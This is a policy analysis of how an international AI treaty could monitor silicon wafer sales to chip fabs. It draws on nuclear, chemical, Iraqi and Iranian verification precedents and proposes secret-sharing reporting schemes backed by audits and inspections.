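The IAEA gets more detailed trade data than the OPCW. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a state's nuclear inspection agreement, after inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that the protocol's reporting lists give inspectors a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities.

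Article 2.a.(ix) of the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), the version for most EU countries, requires governments to send the IAEA quarterly reports on each export of listed goods. The reports give the date and the goods' "identity, quantity, location of intended use in the receiving State". The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter declared. According to Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, this information helps the IAEA judge whether a state's declarations are consistent and complete.

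This is a much better model for wafers, because a report on each delivery would let inspectors compare its destination with the list of declared fabs. It would also be faster, since reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter and the IAEA therefore receives them within about five months of the oldest sale. The invented fab would buy 22,000 extra wafers in that time, a third of what it could buy under the yearly chemical timetable.

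The protocol can rely on individual reports because most of the goods on its list are specialised and rarely traded. Baker similarly imagines an AI treaty under which states report advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. But the nuclear list, in Annex II of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, also includes a few bulk materials. Graphite counts only if it is pure and dense enough for a reactor, and if exports to one country exceed 30 tonnes in 12 months. A wafer treaty could similarly define reportable wafers by diameter and grade, so makers wouldn't have to report every cheap test wafer. The treaty would also need a way to detect fabs that bought test wafers to make chips on.

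Article 2.a.(ix) covers only exports, and a wafer treaty with the same limit would miss some of the most important sales. GlobalWafers could deliver to TSMC within Taiwan without anyone reporting it. The EU version covers only exports that leave the bloc, so a German plant could also supply a fab in Ireland without a report. The lists date from the 1990s, and Goodman and Stern consider how to update them. The IAEA's board can amend them on expert advice. A wafer treaty would need a similarly simple way to amend its list, since fabs may one day make AI chips on wafers of a different size or material.

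The IAEA has stricter confidentiality rules than the OPCW. Article 15 of the model protocol requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and the underlying inspection agreements generally forbid it to share a state's information with other states, apart from specific information it gives its board. Wafer makers and their customers would probably prefer this rule, but governments would have to trust the inspectorate's conclusions without seeing most of the records behind them.

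### Reports of suspicious enquiries

The IAEA also seeks information about suspicious enquiries that never led to a sale. In 2004, after investigators exposed the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the agency set up a team to analyse the nuclear trade. It later began asking governments to let their companies share such enquiries voluntarily. For example, a company might receive a request for unusually strong steel from an unknown trading firm that won't name the user. If the company refuses, there is no export to report, but the enquiry may still be a useful clue.

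An unusual request for samples is a stronger clue when several suppliers report it. Suppose an unfamiliar buyer asks SUMCO, Siltronic and GlobalWafers for samples of the same leading-edge wafer. Each maker sees one odd email and may ignore it, but an inspectorate with all three reports would see that someone is trying to supply a new fab.

Voluntary reporting should work better for enquiries than for regular sales, because the wafer maker would not be revealing an existing customer's secrets and might want an excuse to turn the buyer down. The IAEA keeps most of its trade analysis confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often these tips have led to anything.

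### How growth media exposed Iraq's biological weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. The commission's best evidence against this denial was Iraq's purchases of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria.

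In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed what it knew and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. The review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists and, later, the British government's Iraq Inquiry. The Middle East Policy Council reported that late that year the inspectors discovered that an import office in Iraq's military industry ministry had bought growth media.

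In December 1994, UNSCOM asked several governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq. According to intelligence experts cited by the news agency JTA, Israel gave UNSCOM copies of documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of such materials in the 1980s.

The inspectors traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth media from Oxoid and other suppliers, and could account for about 22. Iraq said the media were for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years. Iraq produced documents to explain the purchases, but the inspectors proved they were forged, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. In March 1995, at least two members of the Security Council were pressing to lift trade sanctions, but by then the evidence was strong enough to convince them that Iraq was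 hiding a major programme.

Iraq relented on 1 July. According to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995), UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, announced that Iraq had provided information about its biological arsenal, including what had happened to the 17 tonnes. Iraq still denied filling weapons, and admitted it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected in August and the inspectors received a large cache of documents.

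According to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, a US intelligence estimate also concluded that the growth media forced Iraq's admission. The estimate was notoriously wrong about the weapons Iraq still had in 2002, but it agrees with the inspectors' account on this point.

The balance worked mainly because Iraq had so little lawful use for what it bought. Iraq also imported the media, so suppliers abroad held records that Iraq could not forge. Finally, the inspectors had unusual power. They could visit hospitals and warehouses, and Iraq needed their approval before the Security Council would consider letting it export oil freely again.

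Even with these advantages, the inspectors needed about four years to expose purchases that Iraq had mostly made in 1988, and they never learned exactly what Iraq had produced. Iraq admitted to making 30,000 litres of concentrated biological agents, but UNSCOM estimated that Iraq's output of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times higher than it claimed. In its final accounting, UNSCOM (1999) said it could not present a material balance for the biological programme because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. It was also still waiting for some governments to answer questions about Iraq's foreign purchases.

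The size of the job helps explain the delay. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, found that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided major items that Iraq used directly in its banned weapons programmes. It was still using information from suppliers when it drew up its list of unresolved questions years later.

### Iran: approval before the sale

The 2015 nuclear deal created a procurement channel through which Iran could lawfully buy certain nuclear and dual-use goods if other governments approved each sale first. This allowed others to monitor the purchases. Before 2003, Iran had obtained much of what it needed for its nuclear and missile work through front companies, universities and diplomatic channels, according to the Washington Institute.

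Under the procurement channel of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA), a state whose company wanted to sell something to Iran sent a proposal to the UN Security Council. A working group from the deal's Joint Commission assessed the proposal and recommended whether to approve it, according to the Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017). Seven states, including Iran, sat on the group. They decided by consensus within 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, and the Security Council then had five days to decide, according to VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*.

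The group handled very few cases. It reported to the Security Council every six months, under rules set by the Joint Commission (2016). One report (UN Security Council, 2017) covered 10 proposals, of which the group recommended 5 for approval. Another (UN Security Council, 2018) covered 13, of which it recommended 8. A later report covered only 5 new proposals, all from one state.

Even at this pace, the Institute for Science and International Security thought the deadlines left too little time to establish that the Iranian buyers were not military. The channel also covered only the sales that governments submitted. A smuggler would avoid it, but any purchase that inspectors later found outside the channel would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

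An inspectorate could approve a yearly quantity for each pair of fab and supplier this way, but it couldn't approve every wafer delivery, since the invented fab alone receives 1,760 boxes a month. With 200 pairs, it would handle about 100 approvals every six months, roughly eight times as many as the Iran group handled in its 2018 report. Inspectors would have a clear limit to enforce, and a wafer maker would know when to refuse an order. Fabs would ask for generous limits, much as chipmakers overestimated their needs during the pandemic shortage. A fab that expected to need 44,000 wafers a month but won approval for 50,000 could divert 6,000 a month without exceeding its limit.

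The consensus rule would be dangerous for wafers, because the United States or China could use it to cut off the supply of wafers to the other's fabs. Approval would have to be automatic unless the inspectorate found a specific problem.

The channel also depended on the wider deal. The United States left the deal in May 2018, but the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) shows that the working group was still reporting seven years later. The channel lost its purpose in September 2025, when earlier UN sanctions on Iran came back into force over Russian and Chinese objections. Wafer makers would want to know in advance what would happen to their records if an AI treaty collapsed.

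### Why wafers are harder to track than growth media

Iraq's missing growth media would have met its hospitals' needs for at least 85 years. If the invented fab bought 4,400 extra wafers a month for a year, it would have 52,800 extra wafers, or about five weeks of its normal purchases. A stockpile as conspicuous as Iraq's would have to hold 85 years' worth, or roughly 45 million wafers, more than a third of the world's yearly supply.

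The comparison with Iraq works much better for a buyer that has no declared fab. A university laboratory might use a few hundred 300 mm wafers a year. A trading company that ordered 4,400 leading-edge wafers a month and could not name the fab would have no good explanation, just as hospital use could not explain Iraq's tonnes of growth media. Checking for such orders helps only if a secret fab buys wafers directly, not through a declared fab.

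A check like the one in Iraq works only if at least some of the records come from outside the inspected state. Iraq had to import its growth media, whereas a state such as China could order wafers from domestic makers, and inspectors would then depend on records that the state could alter. They could compare these records with the makers' purchases of polysilicon, but China also makes most of the world's polysilicon.

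### Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA

Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, but IAEA inspectors still check its nuclear facilities. Taiwan's government, officially the Republic of China, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and lost its UN seat to the People's Republic in October 1971. That December it signed a three-way inspection agreement with the United States and the IAEA, days before the IAEA's board excluded it. The agency still applies that agreement, along with one from 1969, and avoids the question of statehood by referring to "Taiwan, China" in its reports. It also applies the measures of the Additional Protocol there, so Taiwan already has some experience of reporting sensitive exports to an international body it cannot join.

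The arrangement has lasted partly because the United States supplied Taiwan's nuclear industry and could insist on inspections in return. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected and told the US what he knew, the US made Taiwan end its secret work towards a bomb, which the inspections had not stopped. China also has reason to tolerate the inspections, since it doesn't want a nuclear-armed Taiwan.

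An AI inspectorate could sign a similar agreement with Taiwan and the United States without settling Taiwan's legal status. Washington would again have influence, because TSMC depends on American chipmaking equipment and customers. Taiwan would still have to pass its own law requiring GlobalWafers to report. Taiwan's national authority should send the records straight to the inspectorate, because routing them through Washington would revive the 2021 dispute in which TSMC refused to give US officials its customers' data.

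A similar arrangement for chips would be politically harder because Taiwan's chip industry matters far more to the rest of the world than its nuclear industry ever did. China might demand access to the data or insist that Taiwan report through Beijing. Taiwan would have no vote if other members later changed the rules. It would also depend on the United States staying in the treaty, although adding a second partner to the agreement, such as Japan, could reduce that risk.

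Without such an arrangement, Taiwan could be left outside a wafer treaty, as it is outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW does not inspect Taiwan's chemical plants. Members of the convention may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and must get a certificate of intended use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. When a member does export to a non-member, the OPCW has the seller's figure but no buyer's declaration to compare it with. If a wafer treaty had the same gap, inspectors could learn what Japan and Germany shipped to TSMC, but they would have no declared production to check it against and no record of what GlobalWafers delivered.

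## How could wafer sales be reported without exposing each customer?

Wafer makers could submit their sales in a scrambled form that lets inspectors learn a fab's total purchases without seeing what each supplier sold. The system could also reveal only whether that total matches the fab's own declaration. Organisations have used this technique on farmers' bids, company finances and pay data. It keeps figures private but can't stop a maker from entering a false one, so inspectors would still need the right to open some records and check them against real deliveries.

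### Five ways to report

Suppose the invented fab buys 48,400 wafers a month from A, B and C but tells the inspectorate it bought 44,000. The table compares five ways the suppliers' figures could reach inspectors.

| Design | What inspectors learn | What could leak | How to cheat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records to the inspectorate | Every delivery to every fab | Everything, in one theft | A maker leaves out deliveries |
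| Records to a national authority, which forwards totals | How many wafers a country bought | Company records, from the authority | The authority changes the totals |
| A neutral body pools the figures | Each fab's total, if makers report by fab | Company records, from the neutral body | A maker leaves out deliveries |
| Reports of new customers, new qualifications and large changes | Unusual events | Fabs' expansion plans | Keep every change small |
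| Encrypted comparison | Each fab's total, or only a match or mismatch | Little, unless the server operators collude | A maker enters a false figure |

Full records of each customer's wafer purchases would help inspectors most, because inspectors could follow up patterns that nobody had thought to test for. But a database of those records would be a very attractive target for theft. National totals are safer but nearly useless for monitoring, because one fab's excess purchases would be hard to detect in a total that includes every other fab in the country.

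Reporting only changes in sales would fail in the example. The extra 4,400 wafers raise each supplier's sales to the fab by 10 percent, so if the law required reports of changes above 20 percent, none of the three would report anything. The harmless shift of 8,800 wafers from A to B, described earlier, would trigger two reports. Notices of new customers and new qualifications would still be a useful addition to monthly totals for known fabs, which don't cover a buyer that isn't on the list.

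### How the industry already pools its figures

Wafer makers already send sales data to a neutral body. Seven of them belong to the Silicon Manufacturers Group, a committee of the trade association SEMI: the five large makers, Okmetic of Finland, and Wafer Works of Taiwan. No mainland Chinese company is a member, though China's National Silicon Industry Group bought Okmetic in 2016.

According to SEMI's *Data Collection Methodology*, each company in SEMI's statistics programmes sends a form with its figures to an outside financial firm by secure fax or email. The firm checks the figures, adds them up and gives SEMI only the summary. SEMI compares the summary with market trends and emails a finished report to the participants. That document names the firm as David Powell Inc., but another SEMI account names DMA Financial Services.

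Wafer makers give SEMI their monthly shipments and quarterly revenues, which it divides by destination into North America, Japan, Europe, Taiwan and "Other Pacific". China and South Korea are not listed separately. According to SEMI's *Why Should Companies Participate?*, participants get the report free, and the safeguards for their data date from 1991. Competition law explains much of this caution about data. SEMI's *Antitrust Reminder* bars members from discussing their customers, production plans or market shares with each other, even as a joke.

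Even when sales are pooled, outsiders can learn roughly how large each wafer maker is, because SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor* (2023), a separate product, ranks the top suppliers by share of revenue.

The present figures are far too coarse to show a single fab's purchases, but the method would work if the form had a separate line for each fab. The outside firm could then tell the inspectorate that the hypothetical fab had bought 48,400 wafers, without disclosing the three suppliers' individual figures.

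SEMI's members have little reason to submit false data because they use the results to judge their own performance, but under a treaty, a wafer maker protecting a cheating customer would have a strong reason to do so. The outside firm would also hold records of every leading-edge fab's monthly purchases, so a thief or corrupt employee could steal them all from one office.

Chipmakers pool their own sales data in a similar way through World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). Under WSTS's *Information Management* rules, appointed agents hold the companies' data, and WSTS never receives any single company's revenue. An agent adds estimates for companies that don't take part. An inspectorate couldn't rely on such estimates, because a wafer maker that stays out is the one whose sales data it most needs.

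### Adding up figures that nobody sees

With additive secret sharing, the suppliers don't have to trust any single firm. Three organisations with different interests, such as the inspectorate, an association of wafer makers and a neutral country's statistics office, each run a server. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. All sums wrap round to zero at one million, like an old car's mileage counter passing its highest reading.

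1. A has delivered 24,200 wafers. It picks two random numbers below one million, 613,482 and 870,155. It then calculates the third share, 540,563, so that the three add up to 2,024,200, which wraps round to 24,200.
2. B and C split 14,520 and 9,680 in the same way, with their own random numbers.
3. Each server adds the three shares it has received and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three results. They come to 1,048,400, which wraps round to 48,400.

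| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 613,482 | 870,155 | 540,563 | 24,200 |
| B | 205,917 | 731,064 | 77,539 | 14,520 |
| C | 448,230 | 96,741 | 464,709 | 9,680 |
| Total after wrapping | 267,629 | 697,960 | 82,811 | **48,400** |

No server holds the figures 24,200, 14,520 or 9,680. The operators could recover A's deliveries only by combining the shares from all three servers. If just the operators of servers 1 and 2 combined theirs, they couldn't work out the figure, because each possible figure from 0 to 999,999 matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely.

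The fab can split its declared purchases of 44,000 into shares in the same way. Each server subtracts its share of the declaration from its share of the total, and the three results add up to the gap, 4,400.

The servers have to test whether the gap exceeds some tolerance without revealing the gap itself, so that the only output is a match or a mismatch. The tolerance might be 880 wafers, or 2 percent, to allow for shipping dates. No server can run this test alone, because its own share reveals nothing about the size of the gap. The three servers exchange more masked numbers over several rounds until they reach the answer "mismatch". Fast versions of this step usually assume that the operators follow the agreed procedure and don't collude.

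A fab that openly declared purchases of 48,400 wafers would pass the matching test, so the servers also need to compare purchases with declared wafer starts. They could keep a running total of the excess, split into shares, and test it each month against the three-standard-deviation alarm level from the earlier example. The inspectorate would see "no alarm" for two months and an alarm in the third, the same results it would get from reading every record.

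### What the answer itself gives away

Encryption protects the sales figures each supplier submits, but a published total can still expose them when a fab has only two suppliers. If a fab that bought from suppliers A, B and C stopped buying from C, A could subtract its own sales from the total and learn B's.

If a published report gives only the total wafer sales of three suppliers, A, B and C, then A can subtract its own sales and learn only what B and C sold together. But A and C could work out B's sales by sharing their own figures. If C left and the others' sales stayed the same, the fall in the total would equal C's previous sales.

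Statisticians often protect privacy by refusing to publish results for small groups, but this can exclude much of the data. Bogdanov (2015), of the Estonian company Cybernetica, describes a study of students' tax records in which requiring at least three people per group would have excluded 54 percent of master's students and 78 percent of doctoral students. A rule that withheld results for fabs with fewer than three wafer suppliers would be worse, because a fab could escape monitoring by buying from only two.

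The servers could also add random noise to the result. A Boston system for comparing pay adds a small amount, according to Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. For wafers, this would hurt the inspectors more than it helped the suppliers. If the servers added noise with a standard deviation of 2,200 wafers a month, the same as the assumed natural noise, an excess would take twice as long to reach the alarm level. Supplier A would still know supplier B's monthly sales to within about 15 percent, and if those sales were steady, a year of results would narrow that to about 4 percent.

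It is better not to publish the total. The inspectorate doesn't sell wafers, so it has no sales figure of its own to subtract from the total. If it receives only a yes or no for each fab, even a leak would reveal little.

Inspectors could still extract an exact figure if they could ask unlimited questions. They could change the tolerance each time to halve the possible range, and so find any number up to about 131,000 in 17 questions. The treaty should therefore fix the tests in advance and let each server operator refuse any others.

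### Organisations that have tried it

Secret sharing is one form of secure multiparty computation, which means calculating on data that no single party can see. According to Talviste's *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2015), the first large practical use was in Denmark in 2008. Sugar beet farmers wanted to trade production contracts without revealing how much they could produce. Each of the 1,229 bidders could enter quantities at up to 4,000 prices. The sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and a research project held the secret shares. They used about 12 encrypted comparisons to find the price at which supply equalled demand, and the whole calculation took about 30 minutes. The farmers used the system again in later years.

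An Estonian association of technology companies used additive secret sharing to compare its members' profits, labour costs and exports. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2011) reports encouraging feedback from users. But the association ran the system only twice, both times in 2011, then switched to a more open method because its board no longer felt the need for so much privacy. Talviste notes that although three companies hosted the servers, one person administered them all to save resources and could have recombined the members' figures. A treaty would have to ensure that its three operators were independent in practice.

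The pay system in Boston has lasted much longer. Employers add huge random numbers to their pay totals and send the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party (Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage*). The third party adds up the random numbers, and the university subtracts that sum from the combined masked totals to get the true total. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11 percent of the area's workforce, and found that the gap between men's and women's pay had shrunk from 21 cents in the dollar to 12 in two years (Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026)). Employers take part voluntarily, but Massachusetts has chosen the university to build a platform for a new law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit pay data.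 That platform would combine a legal duty to report with hidden inputs, as a wafer treaty would.

The closest parallel is an Estonian prototype for catching tax fraud. In 2013 the government wanted companies to report their invoices each month for every partner they did more than €1,000 of business with, so that the tax office could match sales with purchases. The president blocked the law, partly because it would create "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets". *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, describes a system that matched invoices while they stayed split into secret shares. The proposed system would run on servers at the tax office, a traders' association and a government registry centre. Tax officers would see only a risk score for each company, and could then ask for the full records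 of the risky ones.

The prototype flagged buyers that claimed more purchases than their sellers had reported, because overstating purchases lowers a buyer's tax bill. A fab making undeclared chips would instead understate its wafer purchases, so a wafer system should flag any fab whose suppliers report selling it more wafers than it declared buying.

In tests on made-up data, the prototype was slow but usable. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that it could process a month of data, 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. An inspectorate monitoring 50 fabs and 200 fab-supplier pairs would have so little data that speed would hardly matter.

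The tax office accepted that the privacy protection was better than anything it had, but disliked having to show its fraud tests to the other server operators. The president later approved an amended law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the tax office built a version without encryption. An inspectorate might well also choose to do without encryption if governments let it. Encryption would be most useful if Taiwan or South Korea refused to pass a reporting law without it.

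The tax office's worry applies to wafers too, since a fab that knows the exact alarm level can stay just below it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verifiers might open some technical details to public scrutiny and keep others secret. Wafer inspectors could publish the monthly tests, which the server operators have to know anyway, and keep secret which records they will check by hand.

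States could also send plain records to a computer that all sides have examined, like the data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, and let only short results out. Some chips already support Confidential Computing, which lets only an agreed program read the data, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. For a small monthly table of wafer deliveries, secret sharing seems better because it runs on ordinary servers and no single machine holds the full records.

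### A false figure stays false

None of these methods ensures that the figures suppliers enter are true. If supplier A delivers 24,200 wafers but enters 19,800, the three suppliers' figures add up to 44,000 and the servers report a match.

Encryption can even hide some crude lies. A company with no sales to the fab could enter 995,600, which after wrapping has the same effect as entering minus 4,400. A person reading the report would spot that, but each server receives only a random-looking share. The servers would therefore have to check together that each entry is in a plausible range.

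Other cryptographic tools can at least show whether a maker has changed its records later. A digital signature shows who sent a report. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and Scher and Thiergart explain that only the same document produces the same code. Every month, a maker could send inspectors a hash of each delivery record but keep the records. If an alarm led inspectors to ask for a record, they could use its hash to check that nobody had altered it since. The maker should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out what the record says by trying every plausible delivery until the code matched.

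Arms control researchers have worked out versions of this idea for nuclear weapons. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that a state commit to a complete declaration of its military sites at the start, then reveal it in stages as inspections and diplomacy advance. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies related tools to individual warheads through a "Warhead Passport". Both schemes still need inspectors to compare the declaration with the real objects.

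Audited accounts are the easiest place to start with wafers. A maker's reported deliveries to all its customers should add up to its total shipments. The Estonian prototype made a similar comparison on encrypted data and flagged companies whose itemised sales fell far short of their declared total. But at $100 a wafer, 4,400 missing wafers a month would be worth about $5.3 million a year, well under half a percent of Siltronic's sales in 2025. An ordinary financial audit could miss that, so the treaty should require auditors to count wafers as well as money, from the crystals a plant grows to its shipments, scrap and stock. Baker and colleagues note that companies can forge financial documents, though this is harder when whistleblowers have a safe way to report it.

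Customs data are useful for checking exports because they come from outside both companies, but they miss domestic sales. The international customs heading for wafers, 3818, covers discs of every size and some other materials, so inspectors would need the documents for each shipment rather than the published statistics.

Carriers keep delivery records too. The 4,400 extra wafers would fill 176 boxes a month, which somebody has to collect, deliver and sign for. Inspectors could compare a sample of receipts with the maker's shipment numbers, though this check is weaker if the maker uses its own lorries.

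Site visits are the strongest check because inspectors can start from the wafers themselves. At the fab, they could pick boxes from the storeroom and ask the supplier for the matching entries in its report. If A had left 4,400 of the fab's 48,400 wafers out of its report, 1 box in 11 would have no entry, and a random sample of 25 boxes would have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one such box. That assumes the fab stores the unreported boxes with the others. A careful fab would keep them elsewhere, so inspectors should also visit the wafer maker, choose finished lots from its production records and trace where each one went.

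A state that controls both the wafer maker and the fab can forge all the paperwork, so inspectors there would have to rely on physical counts and on people willing to talk.

### The smallest useful report

A wafer maker needs to report only a few facts about each delivery of 300 mm wafers.

| Field | Why inspectors need it |
|---|---|
| Month of delivery, and of withdrawal for consignment stock | Makes different makers' figures comparable |
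| Maker and plant of origin | Shows which state must vouch for the report |
| Shipment number | Removes duplicates and lets inspectors trace boxes |
| Buyer, and the fab that will use the wafers | Covers sales through resellers |
| Delivery address | Shows whether the wafers went to a declared site |
| Number of wafers, with returns listed separately | Gives the fab's total |
| Broad category: prime or test, polished or epitaxial | Shows whether the wafers suit the fab's declared products |

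The report can leave out prices, contract terms, forecasts, exact product codes and specifications. Inspectors don't need this information for the monthly tests, and it includes some of the details most likely to conflict with Taiwanese and South Korean secrecy laws.

Wafer makers should report every month, within about 15 days of the month's end. If the invented fab began buying 4,400 extra wafers a month in January, the alarm would come in mid-April. Quarterly reports with a 60-day deadline, as for nuclear exports, would delay it until the end of May. In those six weeks the fab would buy another 6,600 undeclared wafers, enough for about 215,000 working dies on the earlier assumptions.

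Wafer makers would need to report new customers, sample requests and new qualifications in separate notices, perhaps within two weeks. These notices would have to be in readable form, because a test that adds up deliveries can't pick out an unfamiliar company asking for ten boxes of wafers. Only a small team at the inspectorate should see them, since they could reveal an honest fab's plans a year in advance.

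For regular deliveries, each maker would keep its detailed records, send hashes of them to its national authority and split the quantities among the three servers. The inspectorate would normally learn only whether each fab had passed the agreed tests. During the first year, it would also need to see every fab's monthly purchase total to set a sensible alarm level.

After an alarm, named inspectors could open all suppliers' records for that fab, going back perhaps 12 months. With the three-standard-deviation threshold and independent noise, false alarms would expose the records of fewer than one honest fab a year out of 50. Inspectors should also open a few randomly chosen records each quarter, so that a maker could not count on a false entry staying sealed. Other governments would receive the inspectorate's conclusions but not the records, which is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's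 Confidentiality Annex.

The treaty should also specify what happens to the data if the treaty collapses. Recovering a figure requires all three shares, so any one operator could make the stored figures unreadable by deleting its shares. An operator could also do this to sabotage the system while the treaty was in force, so each should keep a sealed backup of its shares in a country that the other two accept.
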